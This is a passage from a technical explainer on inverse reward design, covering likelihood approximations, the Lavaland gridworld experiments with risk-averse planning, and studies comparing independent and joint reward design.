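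This holds only if step 1 and step 2 use the same model of the agent. Suppose someone computes φ̃ with an ordinary planner that always takes the best path. The averaged features are then (1, 0, 0), and at β = 1 the likelihood is 0.881 for a, 0.982 for (2, −2, 0) and almost exactly 1 for (10, −10, 0). It keeps rising with the size of the weights and has no maximum. These strong preferences come from fitting perfectly consistent behaviour with a model in which the agent sometimes makes mistakes, not from anything in Alice's proxy.

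Approximate algorithms can cause a smaller mismatch. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms for maximum-entropy IRL compute expected features only approximately in stochastic environments, and that existing implementations had largely followed them. Their exact algorithm runs in time linear in the length of the longest demonstration, and it learned rewards better in their experiments. In MaxEnt-Z, the peak would move away from the proxy if φ̃ and the constant had different errors.

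### How much uncertainty it adds

The second derivative determines how sharply the likelihood falls away from the proxy. In the two-path world, the likelihood depends on the weights only through the gap between dirt and grass, which is 2 for the proxy a. If p is the probability of taking path A, the curvature in the gap is β p(1 − p), or 0.105β at the proxy. The usual approximation sets the standard deviation to one over the square root of the curvature, which gives 3.1 at β = 1 and 1.4 at β = 5. Because of the square root, Alice must be worth four times as many demonstrations to halve the robot's uncertainty. The covariance for lava is zero, so no value of β reduces the uncertainty about its weight.

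The approximation is rough because the likelihood is lopsided. Of the imagined demonstrations, 88% take dirt and 12% take grass, so a candidate that prefers grass conflicts with most of them, while one that very strongly prefers dirt conflicts only with the 12%. With a flat prior on the gap and β = 5, the posterior peaks at 2, but its mean is 2.9 and its standard deviation is 2.0. With β = 1, the mean rises to about 8.

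So the claim that MaxEnt-Z does not change the best guess holds for the most probable weights but not for the average weights. A robot that maximises expected reward plans with the average weights, so under the flat prior it would act as though Alice cared considerably more about the terrain than her proxy implies.

### Averaging over trajectories or over proxies

The exact likelihood has a gradient of the same form, but with a different average:

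β(φ̃ − Σ P(v | w, M̃) φ̃(v)),

where the sum runs over the proxies v that Alice could have written. MaxEnt-Z compares the robot's behaviour under the proxy with what a robot would do if it had reward w. The exact likelihood compares it with the behaviour that a designer who wants w would bring about on average, including through her mistakes.

The exact gradient need not be zero at the proxy. If Alice wants a and has her original three options, then at β = 1 the behaviour she brings about has an average dirt count of 0.677, while the proxy she actually wrote gives 0.881. The gradient at a is therefore 0.204 for dirt and −0.204 for grass, so the likelihood rises as the preference for dirt gets stronger.

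In the two-path world, the two formulas give the following values for the candidates and for an added one, (2, −2, 0), which equals 2a.

| Candidate | Exact, β = 1 | MaxEnt-Z, β = 1 | Exact, β = 5 | MaxEnt-Z, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, −1, 0) | 0.593 | 0.694 | 0.978 | 0.161 |
| (2, −2, 0) | 0.790 | 0.610 | 0.9995 | 0.084 |
| c = (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.031 |
| b = (−1, 1, 0) | 0.129 | 0.151 | 0.0005 | 0.00008 |

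Only ratios within a column affect the posterior. The MaxEnt-Z values at β = 5 are small because they describe five demonstrations instead of one, and each is the fifth power of the value at β = 1.

The two methods give the same ratio for a and b, 4.6 at β = 1 and about 2,030 at β = 5. Both methods use the same numerators by definition, and a and b have equal constants under either method because swapping dirt and grass turns one candidate into the other.

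The exact model and MaxEnt-Z disagree about c, the candidate that is indifferent between the paths. The exact likelihood of c is one third at any β, and no likelihood can exceed one, so the exact likelihood ratio of a to c is at most 3, however careful the designer is. Under MaxEnt-Z the ratio is 1.4 at β = 1, 5.2 at β = 5 and about 27 at β = 10, and it grows without limit. With equal priors on a, b and c, MaxEnt-Z underestimates the posterior of a for a careless designer (0.516 at β = 1, where the exact value is 0.562) and overestimates it for a careful one (0.837 at β = 5, where the exact value is 0.746).

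This happens because β means different things in the two formulas. In the exact likelihood, Alice makes one choice, and β measures how carefully she makes it. In MaxEnt-Z, an expert with a fixed level of care makes β choices. One choice among three options can provide only limited information, but repeated choices keep adding more.

The constants coincide in one special case, when β = 1, the robot follows a single path under each proxy, and each path has exactly one proxy. Summing over proxies is then the same as summing over paths. Real sets of proxies are unlikely to match paths one-to-one, since many different weights usually produce the same path.

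The MaxEnt-Z value also doesn't depend on which other proxies Alice could have written. Adding (1, −1, −10) to her options lowers the exact likelihood of a, but the MaxEnt-Z value stays at 0.694. This helps when the set of possible proxies is unknown, but MaxEnt-Z doesn't compare Alice's proxy with the ones she didn't choose.

### How strong are the designer's preferences?

Doubling *a* lowers its MaxEnt-Z value from 0.694 to 0.610 but raises its exact value from 0.593 to 0.790. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the scale of the weights from the same proxy.

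Under a, the robot takes the grass path 12% of the time. MaxEnt-Z treats those trips as demonstrations by an expert who knows her own preferences. An expert with weights (2, −2, 0) would take grass only 1.8% of the time, so 12% suggests a weaker preference. In the exact model, the trips over grass result from the robot's limitations, and Alice did the best she could with the proxies available. If she cared twice as much about the terrain, she would have had more reason to avoid b and c, so her choice of a would have been more likely.

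However, the exact answer depends on which proxies Alice could have written. Suppose she could also have written (10, −10, 0), which keeps the robot off grass almost entirely. At β = 1 the exact likelihood is then 0.339 for a, 0.348 for (2, −2, 0) and 0.084 for (10, −10, 0). Someone with very strong preferences would have used the stronger proxy, so writing a becomes evidence that Alice's preferences are moderate. With only the original three proxies, the likelihood approaches 1 as the gap grows, so a flat prior on the gap gives a posterior that can't be normalised. MaxEnt-Z always penalises extreme weights in this world, which makes it easier to use with a vague prior.

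Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change which path is best. But training sets the scale of only the dirt and grass weights, while the lava weight comes from the prior. Suppose one route has two steps of dirt and one of lava, another has two steps of grass, and the robot expects lava to have a weight of −5. If the dirt and grass weights are 1 and −1, the routes are worth −3 and −2, so the robot takes the grass. If they are 2 and −2, the routes are worth −1 and −4, so it drives through the lava.

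## The Lavaland experiment

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both approximations in Lavaland, a simulated version of Alice's story. A robot moves in four directions on a grid whose cells are dirt, grass, lava or a target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. A simulated designer supplies a proxy reward for a training map without lava, and the robot must then cross a test map with lava.

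The maps came from a distribution that favours neighbouring cells of the same type, so terrain tends to form patches. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, so lava replaced a twentieth of each familiar terrain. A penalty for straying from these proportions kept the amount of lava similar across test maps.

One robot optimised the proxy literally, while two IRD robots inferred a posterior, one with Sample-Z and the other with MaxEnt-Z. The IRD robots then planned cautiously by choosing the route that did best under the most pessimistic weights in a sample from the posterior. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

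### Four versions of the oversight

In the side-effects condition, the robot has a separate indicator for each of the four terrains, and the lava indicator is always zero in training.

The two-sensor condition models reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. Each of the robot's two sensors classifies cells as dirt, grass or target, which gives six features. In training, both sensors classify every cell correctly. On the test map, sensor 1 classifies lava as grass and sensor 2 classifies it as a target.

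Suppose that a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, and that the designer puts all the weight on sensor 2. The literal robot then values a lava cell as highly as a real target and heads for whichever is closer. But the same weights on sensor 1 would have produced identical behaviour in training, and they make lava worth −0.2. So would a target weight of 11 on sensor 1 and −10 on sensor 2, which can make lava worth −10.2. A real target is worth 1 under every such split, so the cautious robot goes there. (A caption in the paper puts the proxy's weight on the sensor that sees grass, which would give the literal robot no reason to enter lava. The main text implies the arrangement described here.)

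The other two conditions replace the indicators with 50 numbers that the robot observes in each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants a target to be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she forgets that lava might exist.

In the raw-observation condition, she samples 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fits a linear regression from the 50 numbers to those values. In the classifier condition, she trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and uses the three values as weights on the labels. In both conditions, the proxy's reward for lava is unintended, since it depends on where lava's observations happen to fall.

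### Results

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the results in a bar chart and in words, but do not give numerical rates. In the two indicator conditions, both IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot, and the researchers describe their avoidance as reliable. The pattern was nearly the same with raw observations. All three robots did much worse with classifier outputs.

The text doesn't discuss differences between Sample-Z and MaxEnt-Z. The experiment therefore gives some support to both but little help in choosing between them, even though they can give considerably different estimates of how strong a designer's preferences are.

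The classifier condition was hard for the literal robot because a single lava cell mislabelled as a "target" is enough to attract it. A ten-by-ten map with 5% lava has five lava cells. If the classifier gave each of them one of its three labels at random, the chance that at least one became a "target" would be 87%. Real errors would not be independent, since lava cells resemble one another, but more lava cells still mean more chances for a false target.

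IRD had a different problem because the proxy's behaviour in training came from a robot that planned using labels, which jump abruptly from one value to another as the observation changes. The inference had to find a linear reward that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. Finding a match is considerably easier when the proxy is already linear in the raw observations.

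### Planning for the worst sampled reward

To see what the cautious planner adds, suppose Alice's robot must choose between two four-step routes. One has three steps on dirt and one on lava. The other goes round the lava, with two steps on dirt and two on grass. Three candidate weight vectors agree with her proxy about dirt and grass: a = (1, −1, 0), d = (1, −1, −10) and e = (1, −1, 10). Lava is as good under e as it is bad under d. Training gives all three equal likelihoods. Assume that the prior does not favour any of them either.

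| Weights | Through the lava | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 |
| d | −7 | 0 |
| e | 13 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 0 |
| Worst case | −7 | 0 |

A robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, exactly as it would if it took the proxy literally. Averaging removes the uncertainty that the inference took such trouble to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights w_1, w_2 and so on from the posterior and choose the trajectory ξ that maximises

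min over i of w_i·φ(ξ).

This robot goes round.

The robot is more cautious when it uses more samples, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme weight. Suppose the robot is certain about the weights for dirt and grass, and its prior for the lava weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It drives through the lava unless some sampled weight is below −3. It would therefore drive through 87% of the time with 100 samples and 26% of the time with 1,000. The designer's proxy and preferences are the same in both cases, so the sample size acts as a setting for how much risk the robot will take.

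### One worst case per route, or one per step

The robot can look for the worst weights once for the whole route, as in the formula above, or separately at each step. The per-step version adds up the lowest reward that any sampled weights give to each cell on the route. It is more conservative because the worst case for one cell may come from different weights than the worst case for the next.

Suppose the map contains ice as well as lava, and the sample has only two members. Both value dirt at 1 and grass at −1. One values lava at −10 and ice at 10, and the other reverses those two values. A route with two steps on dirt, one on lava and one on ice is worth 2 under either member, because the lava and ice values cancel. The whole-route planner prefers it to the grassy route, which is worth 0. The per-step planner counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, so it values the route at −18 and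 takes the grassy route instead.

In a preliminary comparison of planners, the choice between per-step and whole-route planning made the largest difference, and per-step planning was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is due to the approximate inference. Per-step planning needs one pessimistic sample for each type of cell, while whole-route planning needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every type at once, and a small set of samples may not include one.

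The per-step version is also easier to compute, because the robot can plan in the ordinary way once it has found the worst value of each cell. The worst case for a whole route does not break down into a sum over steps, so it requires a method based on linear programming.

### Rewards need a reference point

Worst-case planning depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards, which has no effect on a robot that maximises expected reward. If the sample contains only a and d, the robot goes round the lava. Replacing d with (21, 19, 10) adds twenty points to the reward for every terrain. The new weights rank all four-step routes as d does and have the same likelihood, but they give the lava route a value of 73 and the grassy one 80. The lowest value for each route now comes from a, which gives 3 for the lava route and 0 for the grassy one, so the robot drives through the lava.

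Hadfield-Menell ran into this problem in practice. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. The evidence does not determine the constant added to each reward, so the constant drifted at random as a Markov chain sampled the posterior. Which sampled reward counted as the worst then depended more on these constants than on the preferences.

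The remedy is to subtract a reference value c_i from the rewards under each w_i, so that all the sampled rewards agree about something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- **The initial state.** The start has zero reward under all the sampled weights, and the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure about everything else.
- **The training behaviour.** Here c_i = w_i·φ̃, and the robot falls back on reproducing the feature counts that the proxy produced in training.
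- **The other trajectories.** Here c_i = log Σ exp(w_i·φ(ξ)), the logarithm of the maximum-entropy constant. Subtracting it turns a route's reward into its log-probability, so the robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under all the sampled weights.

Using the initial state as the reference fixes the example. If the robot starts on dirt, the reference is four steps on dirt, worth 4 under d and 84 under (21, 19, 10). Under both, the lava route scores 11 points below the reference and the grassy route only 4 below, so the robot again takes the grassy route.

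Comparing each route with other trajectories can lead to the opposite choice. Suppose the sample contains a, d and e, and the only routes are the lava route and the grassy route. The lava route's worst score is about −7, under d. The grassy route's worst score is about −13, under e, because it misses the high reward that e gives to lava. The robot therefore drives through the lava, since that route has the better worst score.

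The reference therefore determines what the robot does by default. If the robot measures reward relative to one particular route, that route scores zero under all the sampled weights, and another route can beat it only by being better under all of them. A robot that used the lava route as its reference would take that route. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell drew the general lesson that someone has to specify what the system should do when it doesn't know what to do, because inference can't determine this.

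The training behaviour worked best in the preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually take a route much like one available in training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

### What the proxy contributes

In the side-effects condition, the proxy gives no information about lava, so the robot's pessimism about lava has to come from the prior and the planner. One referee asked what to do about the prior, and Hadfield-Menell later said on AXRP that they had used a Gaussian one "because we're being lazy". If the Gaussian is centred on zero, the robot avoids lava only because the planner plans for the low end of the distribution of possible lava rewards.

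The proxy still helps by making the robot confident about the terrain other than lava. Suppose the robot ignored Alice's proxy and planned for the worst case under a prior in which each of the three terrain weights could independently be −10, 0 or 10. Every four-step route would then have a worst-case value of −40, whether it used dirt, grass or lava. When the robot learns from the proxy that dirt is better than grass, it has a reason to choose familiar terrain, and lava stands out as a risk because the robot is still uncertain about it.

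Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't separate the effect of the IRD posterior from the effect of risk-averse planning. Their main comparison has no robot that maximises expected reward under the IRD posterior, and none that does risk-averse planning from the prior alone. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that maximising expected utility "isn't going to do much different than optimizing for the literal proxy". If he is right, much of the improvement over the literal robot came from risk-averse planning.

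### How much the experiment shows

No person wrote any of the proxies, so Lavaland doesn't test whether people make the kinds of mistakes that IRD assumes. The first referee of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper called the tasks "simple toy MDPs" and asked for a real-world problem with a reward obtained from a human. The published paper leaves studies with human designers to future work.

The two indicator conditions also used a proxy chosen uniformly at random. IRD assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training, but a random proxy may reward grass and penalise targets. The robot would then draw the wrong conclusion about grass, and the measure would miss the mistake because it counts only lava. These conditions therefore test whether the robot notices what training left undetermined, rather than whether it recovers the true reward.

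Random proxies may also have made the literal robot look worse. The paper doesn't specify whether the random draw included the lava weight. If it did, and positive and negative values were equally likely, about half the proxies rewarded the robot for entering lava, which is a more serious error than Alice's oversight.

Another difficulty is that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner through a preliminary comparison that used the features of the side-effects and two-sensor conditions, then used those conditions again in the main experiment. Picking the best performer on a task tends to exaggerate how well it will do elsewhere. The raw-observation and classifier conditions are less affected because they were not used in the selection.

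The measure also doesn't account for the drawbacks of caution, so a robot that never moved would have a perfect score. The paper doesn't report how often the robots reached the target, how far they went out of their way, or how many runs there were. It also doesn't explain the error bars that the third referee had asked about.

In the side-effects condition, a simple rule against entering terrain absent from training would have kept the robot out of lava wherever another route existed. Such a rule is much harder to write for 50 noisy numbers, which makes the raw-observation condition the most informative success. The likelihood isn't exactly flat in that condition, because each cell has its own random observation and all 50 numbers vary a little in training. The proxy therefore provides weak, accidental evidence about every weight. IRD still avoided lava, which suggests it can tolerate a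 modest amount of such evidence.

### Later tests of the same idea

There appears to be no direct replication of Lavaland from 2025 or 2026, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a small test of the same planning principle. It infers a posterior from an expert's demonstration in a gridworld where one tile has an unknown reward, and the demonstration is consistent with either crossing the tile or going round it. Planning with the average reward gives crossing a value of 8.0 and going round a value of 5.2, so the agent crosses. Planning with the average minus two standard deviations lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes round. This confirms the planner's logic in one more simple world, but it isn't evidence about inference from a proxy because the posterior comes from a demonstration.

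*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a related approach to more complex environments. It trains an agent against adversarial rewards that keep a chosen correlation with a fixed proxy. As in Lavaland, the agent guards against a set of possible true rewards, but the set comes from the assumed correlation rather than from what the training environment left undetermined. The method also needs a reference policy and meaningful features. In the Glucose environment, which has many health-related measurements, those features are hard to choose without expert knowledge. The paper's results show that worst-case reasoning can be useful beyond small grids, but they don't show that IRD's posterior would scale to the same problems.

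### When the unknown thing is good

A robot that avoids lava because the lava's value is uncertain will also avoid good things of uncertain value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a giant pot of gold. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell imagined the strange terrain as a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to its goal. He said this is as plausible as a catastrophe from the robot's point of view. In the example with a, d and e, going round gives up 13 points if e is correct and an average of 3 points across the three candidates.

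Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why the robot shouldn't simply maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell replied that risk aversion can stand in for knowledge missing from the prior, namely that some failures are catastrophic. The prior should have a heavy tail only on the bad side because, as Filan pointed out, making extreme values more likely in a symmetric prior would also make wonderful surprises more likely.

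Suppose the robot gives lava a 10% chance of weight −100 and a 90% chance of weight 0. The expected weight is −10, so the lava route has an expected reward of −7 and the robot avoids it without a special planner. This is a better reason to avoid lava than pessimism for its own sake, but it requires someone to judge how bad unforeseen things are likely to be. Worst-case planning doesn't require making that judgement explicitly, but it will often be too cautious in a world where most novelties are harmless.

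Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that the robot should use its posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with a planner that penalises variance. The planner samples weights from the posterior, computes the reward of the current state under each of them, and subtracts more when these rewards are widely spread. An answer that narrows the range of sampled rewards for a harmless terrain reduces the penalty for crossing it, so the robot need not avoid that terrain forever.

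## Combining one proxy per environment

In Lavaland the designer supplied one proxy for one training map. Designers usually want a reward that works in many situations, and they find one by tuning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) includes accounts from the teams behind eight publications on self-driving cars, all of whom had adjusted a linear reward by trial and error until the learned behaviour satisfied them.

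A designer who tunes one proxy reward for several environments may have to keep revising it, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment may spoil it in another. In 2018, Ratner and colleagues proposed writing a separate proxy for each environment and using Bayesian inference to find the rewards that fit them all. They call this independent reward design, and they call the usual single-proxy approach joint reward design.

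### Two easy proxies instead of one hard one

Suppose Alice has set the penalty for each step on dirt at 0.1 and must choose a penalty between 0 and 1 for each step on grass. In environment 1, the robot can cross one step of grass or take a detour of three steps on dirt. Alice wants it to take the detour, which it does for any grass penalty above 0.3. In environment 2, the detour is four steps long, and she wants the robot to cross the grass, which it does for any grass penalty below 0.4.

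A single reward for both environments needs a penalty between 0.3 and 0.4, which is a tenth of the available range. If Alice can treat the environments separately, she might set the penalty to 0.8 for environment 1 and 0.1 for environment 2. Neither proxy works in the other environment, and their average, 0.45, fails in environment 2. But together they contain the information needed to write a single good reward.

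Ratner and colleagues extract it by multiplying the likelihoods:

P(w | w̃_1, …, w̃_N, M̃_1, …, M̃_N) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃_i | w, M̃_i),

where the product runs over the N environments. Each likelihood is the one from IRD, except that the robot follows the single best trajectory under the proxy instead of choosing at random among good ones. A proxy therefore counts only through the trajectory it produces, and a penalty of 0.9 in environment 1 would have been the same evidence as 0.8.

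The table gives the likelihoods for four candidate penalties when Alice's proxies can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It uses β = 50, because only a few tenths of a point are at stake. The values are probability densities, so they can exceed one.

| Candidate grass penalty | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00015 | 2.50 | 0.0004 |
| 0.35 | 1.38 | 2.23 | 3.07 |
| 0.45 | 1.43 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
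| 0.80 | 1.43 | about 0 | about 0 |

The product favours 0.35, although Alice never wrote it.

### Computing the posterior

Ratner and colleagues estimate each environment's normalising constant much as Sample-Z does, but they average the sampled terms instead of adding them up:

Ẑ_i(w) = (1/K) Σ exp(β w·φ_ik),

where φ_ik contains the feature counts of the best trajectory in environment i under the k-th of K sampled proxies. They assume that proxies lie in a unit hypercube, so each weight has a range of length one. The hypercube's volume is also one, so the average needs no scaling factor.

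Unlike Sample-Z, this formula leaves out the candidate's own term, so stored samples can be reused for every candidate. Five environments with 1,000 samples each then take 5,005 planning runs, including one for each of Alice's proxies, however many candidates the sampler visits. Errors in the constants multiply across environments. If the sampled estimates of all five constants are 10% too low for one candidate and correct for another, the first candidate's likelihood is 69% too high.

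Ratner and colleagues draw weights from the posterior using the Metropolis algorithm, whose acceptance ratio now contains one ratio of constants per environment. Such samplers are still used for linear rewards. *CRED* (2026), for example, uses an adaptive version to infer weights from people's comparisons of trajectories.

In a new environment, the robot maximises expected reward by planning with the posterior's average weights. If Alice had made no mistakes, a flat prior would give a posterior spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, and the robot would plan with 0.35. Ratner and colleagues mention risk-averse planning as an alternative, but they aim to make rewards easier to write rather than to guard against unfamiliar terrain.

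### When the proxies are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the proxies are conditionally independent given the true reward. This means that if we knew w*, seeing Alice's proxy for one environment would not help us predict her proxy for another. Without this assumption, the likelihood of each proxy would depend on the others, and we would need a model of how designers reuse their work.

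The simplest way to violate the assumption is to copy a proxy from one environment to another. At β = 50, Alice's proxy for environment 1 makes a penalty of 0.35 about six times as likely as 0.25. If she uses the same proxy in five such environments, multiplying the five likelihoods raises that ratio to about 7,800, although she made only one decision.

A consistent mistake has the same effect. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. A model with independent errors still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day. Their model assumes that people choose a whole policy, so it learns to predict the longer route. In the cooking game Overcooked, it predicted people's behaviour far more accurately than the model with independent errors. This evidence is about actions, but a designer who misunderstands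 a feature will probably misunderstand it in all five environments. The inference would then treat one misunderstanding as five agreeing observations.

Revising a single reward also creates dependence between its versions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) lets a designer write either a fresh proxy for each new environment or a revised proxy that works in all the environments so far. For revised proxies, the update assumes that each version is independent of the earlier ones. After four rounds, the first environment has contributed to four likelihoods, even if Alice never changed the robot's behaviour there after the first round.

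The proxies may also conflict. Suppose Alice's proxy for one environment sends the robot on a five-step detour to avoid grass, which suggests a penalty above 0.5, while her proxy for another makes it cross grass to save two steps, which suggests a penalty below 0.2. The product of the likelihoods is below one in a million for every candidate penalty, but normalising removes this information. The posterior is nearly flat between 0.2 and 0.5, and makes 0.35 about 38 times as likely as 0.1 and 150 times as likely as 0.6. If one proxy was a mistake, the robot has nearly ruled out the values that the other supports.

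Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, warn that normalising such a product is likely to produce "garbage". For two conflicting rewards, they instead generate trajectories from an agent that sometimes optimises one and sometimes the other, then fit a reward to the mixture by maximum causal entropy IRL. Repeating this with different proportions gives a distribution of rewards. They prove that acting on any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as acting on the worse of the two inputs.

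That guarantee covers the environment used for the inference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that in a new environment, the distribution has to include the true reward, not just one that produces the same behaviour in training. A variant of their method lets each feature's weight come from either input. The resulting distribution covers more possible true rewards but gives less guidance on how to act. They tested both versions only in a toy kitchen environment.

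### The user studies

Ratner and colleagues compared independent and joint design in two experiments with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each participant used both procedures and set the weights with sliders.

In the first experiment, 30 participants designed rewards for five gridworlds, each with a different mixture of coloured terrain and none with every type. Participants saw the path that a hidden true reward produced and tried to reproduce it, first with a separate reward for each gridworld (the independent task) and then with a single reward for all five (the joint task). Ratner and colleagues thought this order might slightly disadvantage the independent task, since participants had practised by the time they reached the joint task, though they may also have been more tired. The researchers then measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the result of each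 task, in 100 randomly generated gridworlds.

The second experiment had 60 participants and used a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The four features measured the distance from the robot's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. This time the researchers varied the order of the two tasks.

Averaged over both experiments, independent design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in the held-out environments. Its ease-of-use ratings were 84.6% higher. In the gridworlds the average rating more than doubled, from 2.35 to 5.49, so the improvement for the arm must have been smaller. The table shows the statistical tests, where F compares the difference between the procedures with the unexplained variation.

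| Independent against joint design | Gridworlds | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time | F = 4.61, p = .04 | F = 10.97, p < .01 |
| Regret, joint reward taken literally | F = 10.32, p < .01 | F = 38.66, p < .0001 |
| Regret, joint reward treated as evidence | F = 15.33, p < .001 | F = 54.68, p < .0001 |
| Ease of use | F = 33.63, p < .0001 | F = 40.76, p < .0001 |

### Treating the joint reward as evidence

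Independent and joint reward design differ in two ways. Independent design has the designer write a separate reward for each environment and treats those rewards as evidence about the true reward, whereas joint design uses one reward for all the environments and normally optimizes it as written. Some of independent design's improvement over joint design could therefore come from the inference alone.

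To separate the two, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the joint reward. They treated it as if the designer had written the same proxy for each of the five environments, multiplied the likelihoods, and planned with the posterior mean. In the gridworlds this reduced the regret of joint design, as they expected, but independent design still had significantly less regret, as it did for the arm.

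The likelihood depends only on the behaviour that each proxy produces. If a participant had reproduced the desired path in all five environments under both procedures, the two posteriors would have been identical apart from sampling error. The remaining difference must therefore come from differences in the paths. Presumably people who had to find one reward for all five environments more often gave up while the robot still took a wrong path in at least one of them.

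The control wrongly treats one decision as five separate ones. Someone who writes a single reward chooses it for its total performance, so the exact likelihood has one normalising constant for all the environments. Ratner and colleagues use a separate constant for each. Suppose the five environments are copies of a world with two paths, and half of all proxies lead to each path. At β = 1, the control makes a one-point preference for the chosen path 6.7 times as likely as indifference, while the exact likelihood makes it 2.0 times as likely. It isn't clear whether this overconfidence helped or hurt joint design in the experiments.

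### How many rewards would do?

Three further studies, each with 80 new participants, looked at when dividing the work helps. The first used the feasible reward set, which contains all the weights that produce the desired trajectory ξ in an environment M, within some tolerance ε:

F_ε(M, ξ) = {w : d(ξ, ξ_w) ≤ ε}.

Here ξ_w is the best trajectory under weights w, and d measures the distance between trajectories. In the gridworlds ε was zero, so the trajectories had to match exactly.

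Alice's environment 1 has a large feasible set, since 70% of grass penalties produce the detour. Suppose another environment has three routes: two steps on grass, one on grass and three on dirt, or seven on dirt. The middle route is best only if the penalty is between 0.3 and 0.4. Alice may have to move the slider many times to find that range, but her proxy then excludes 90% of the possible penalties. In environment 1, she would probably succeed within a try or two but exclude only 30%.

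For a designer who makes no mistakes, the posterior is the prior restricted to the weights in every environment's feasible set. A joint designer has to find a point in this intersection herself, whereas an independent designer needs only one point in each set because the inference computes the intersection. The advantage of independent design is greatest for environments 1 and 2, whose feasible sets cover 70% and 40% of the range but share only 10%. The three-route environment offers no such advantage, because finding a feasible point in it is as hard as finding one that works in both of the others.

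This also explains why averaging the posterior is safer than averaging the proxies. The weights that make a trajectory optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and so does any average of them. The mean of an error-free posterior therefore produces the desired behaviour in every training environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses a similar average and derives a formula for the centre of the set of rewards compatible with an expert's policy.

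Ratner and colleagues chose four groups of five gridworlds, one for each combination of large or small feasible sets and large or small intersections. When designing rewards independently, participants spent less time on environments with larger feasible sets (p < .0001). A larger intersection also seemed to speed up joint design, but the evidence for this was weak on its own (p = .11).

Regret followed the opposite pattern. It was lower when either the feasible sets or the intersection was small, and highest when both were large. Independent design led to less regret overall, but the improvement was significant only for large feasible sets. Each of the four categories contained only one group of gridworlds, so other features of those gridworlds may have contributed to the differences.

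### How many features and environments?

The next study varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each gridworld. Independent design did best with three or four. With two, the trade-off was trivial under either procedure. With all five, participants had to set every weight in every gridworld, so dividing the work made little difference. This pattern was clearest in the ratings. Differences in time and regret at three and four terrains appeared in the comparisons planned in advance, but were not significant after correction for 28 comparisons.

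The last study varied the number of gridworlds. Independent design had lower regret and better ratings at every number, but it was significantly faster only with five gridworlds, not with three, seven or nine. Adding an environment makes joint design harder, but it also requires another proxy in independent design.

Across the three studies, independent design took 25.7% less time and had 43.6% less regret than joint design. These gains were noticeably smaller than in the main experiments. The original gridworlds were close to ideal for independent design because there were five environments, each with only some of the terrains. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Ratner and colleagues make the suitably modest claim that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design.

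### Participants already knew the answer

The main limitation of all these experiments is that participants saw the trajectory they were supposed to produce. Ratner and colleagues did this so that people would agree on what counted as a successful result. The studies therefore test how well people can write a reward for behaviour they have been shown, but not whether people know what they want or whether their wishes are consistent across environments. A hidden reward had generated all the trajectories, so a consistent answer always existed.

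Even this easier task is hard for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips that showed which landings an expert preferred. Five participants saw only the total reward their weights gave each clip, and agents trained on their final rewards reached the landing pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and their agents succeeded in 63% of attempts (p = .042 for the difference), though the groups were very small. Participants adjusted their weights an average of 50 times without the score and 44 times with it. None of them wrote separate rewards for separate environments.

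He and Dragan came closer to ordinary design work by asking 14 robotics experts to write rewards for how they would like a car to merge on a motorway. There was no true reward to compare against, so the researchers counted collisions, departures from the road and other violations. But the experiment compared ways of choosing the next environment, including letting the machine choose it, and no group wrote a single reward for all the environments. It therefore doesn't show whether writing a separate reward for each environment helps people who also have to decide what they want.

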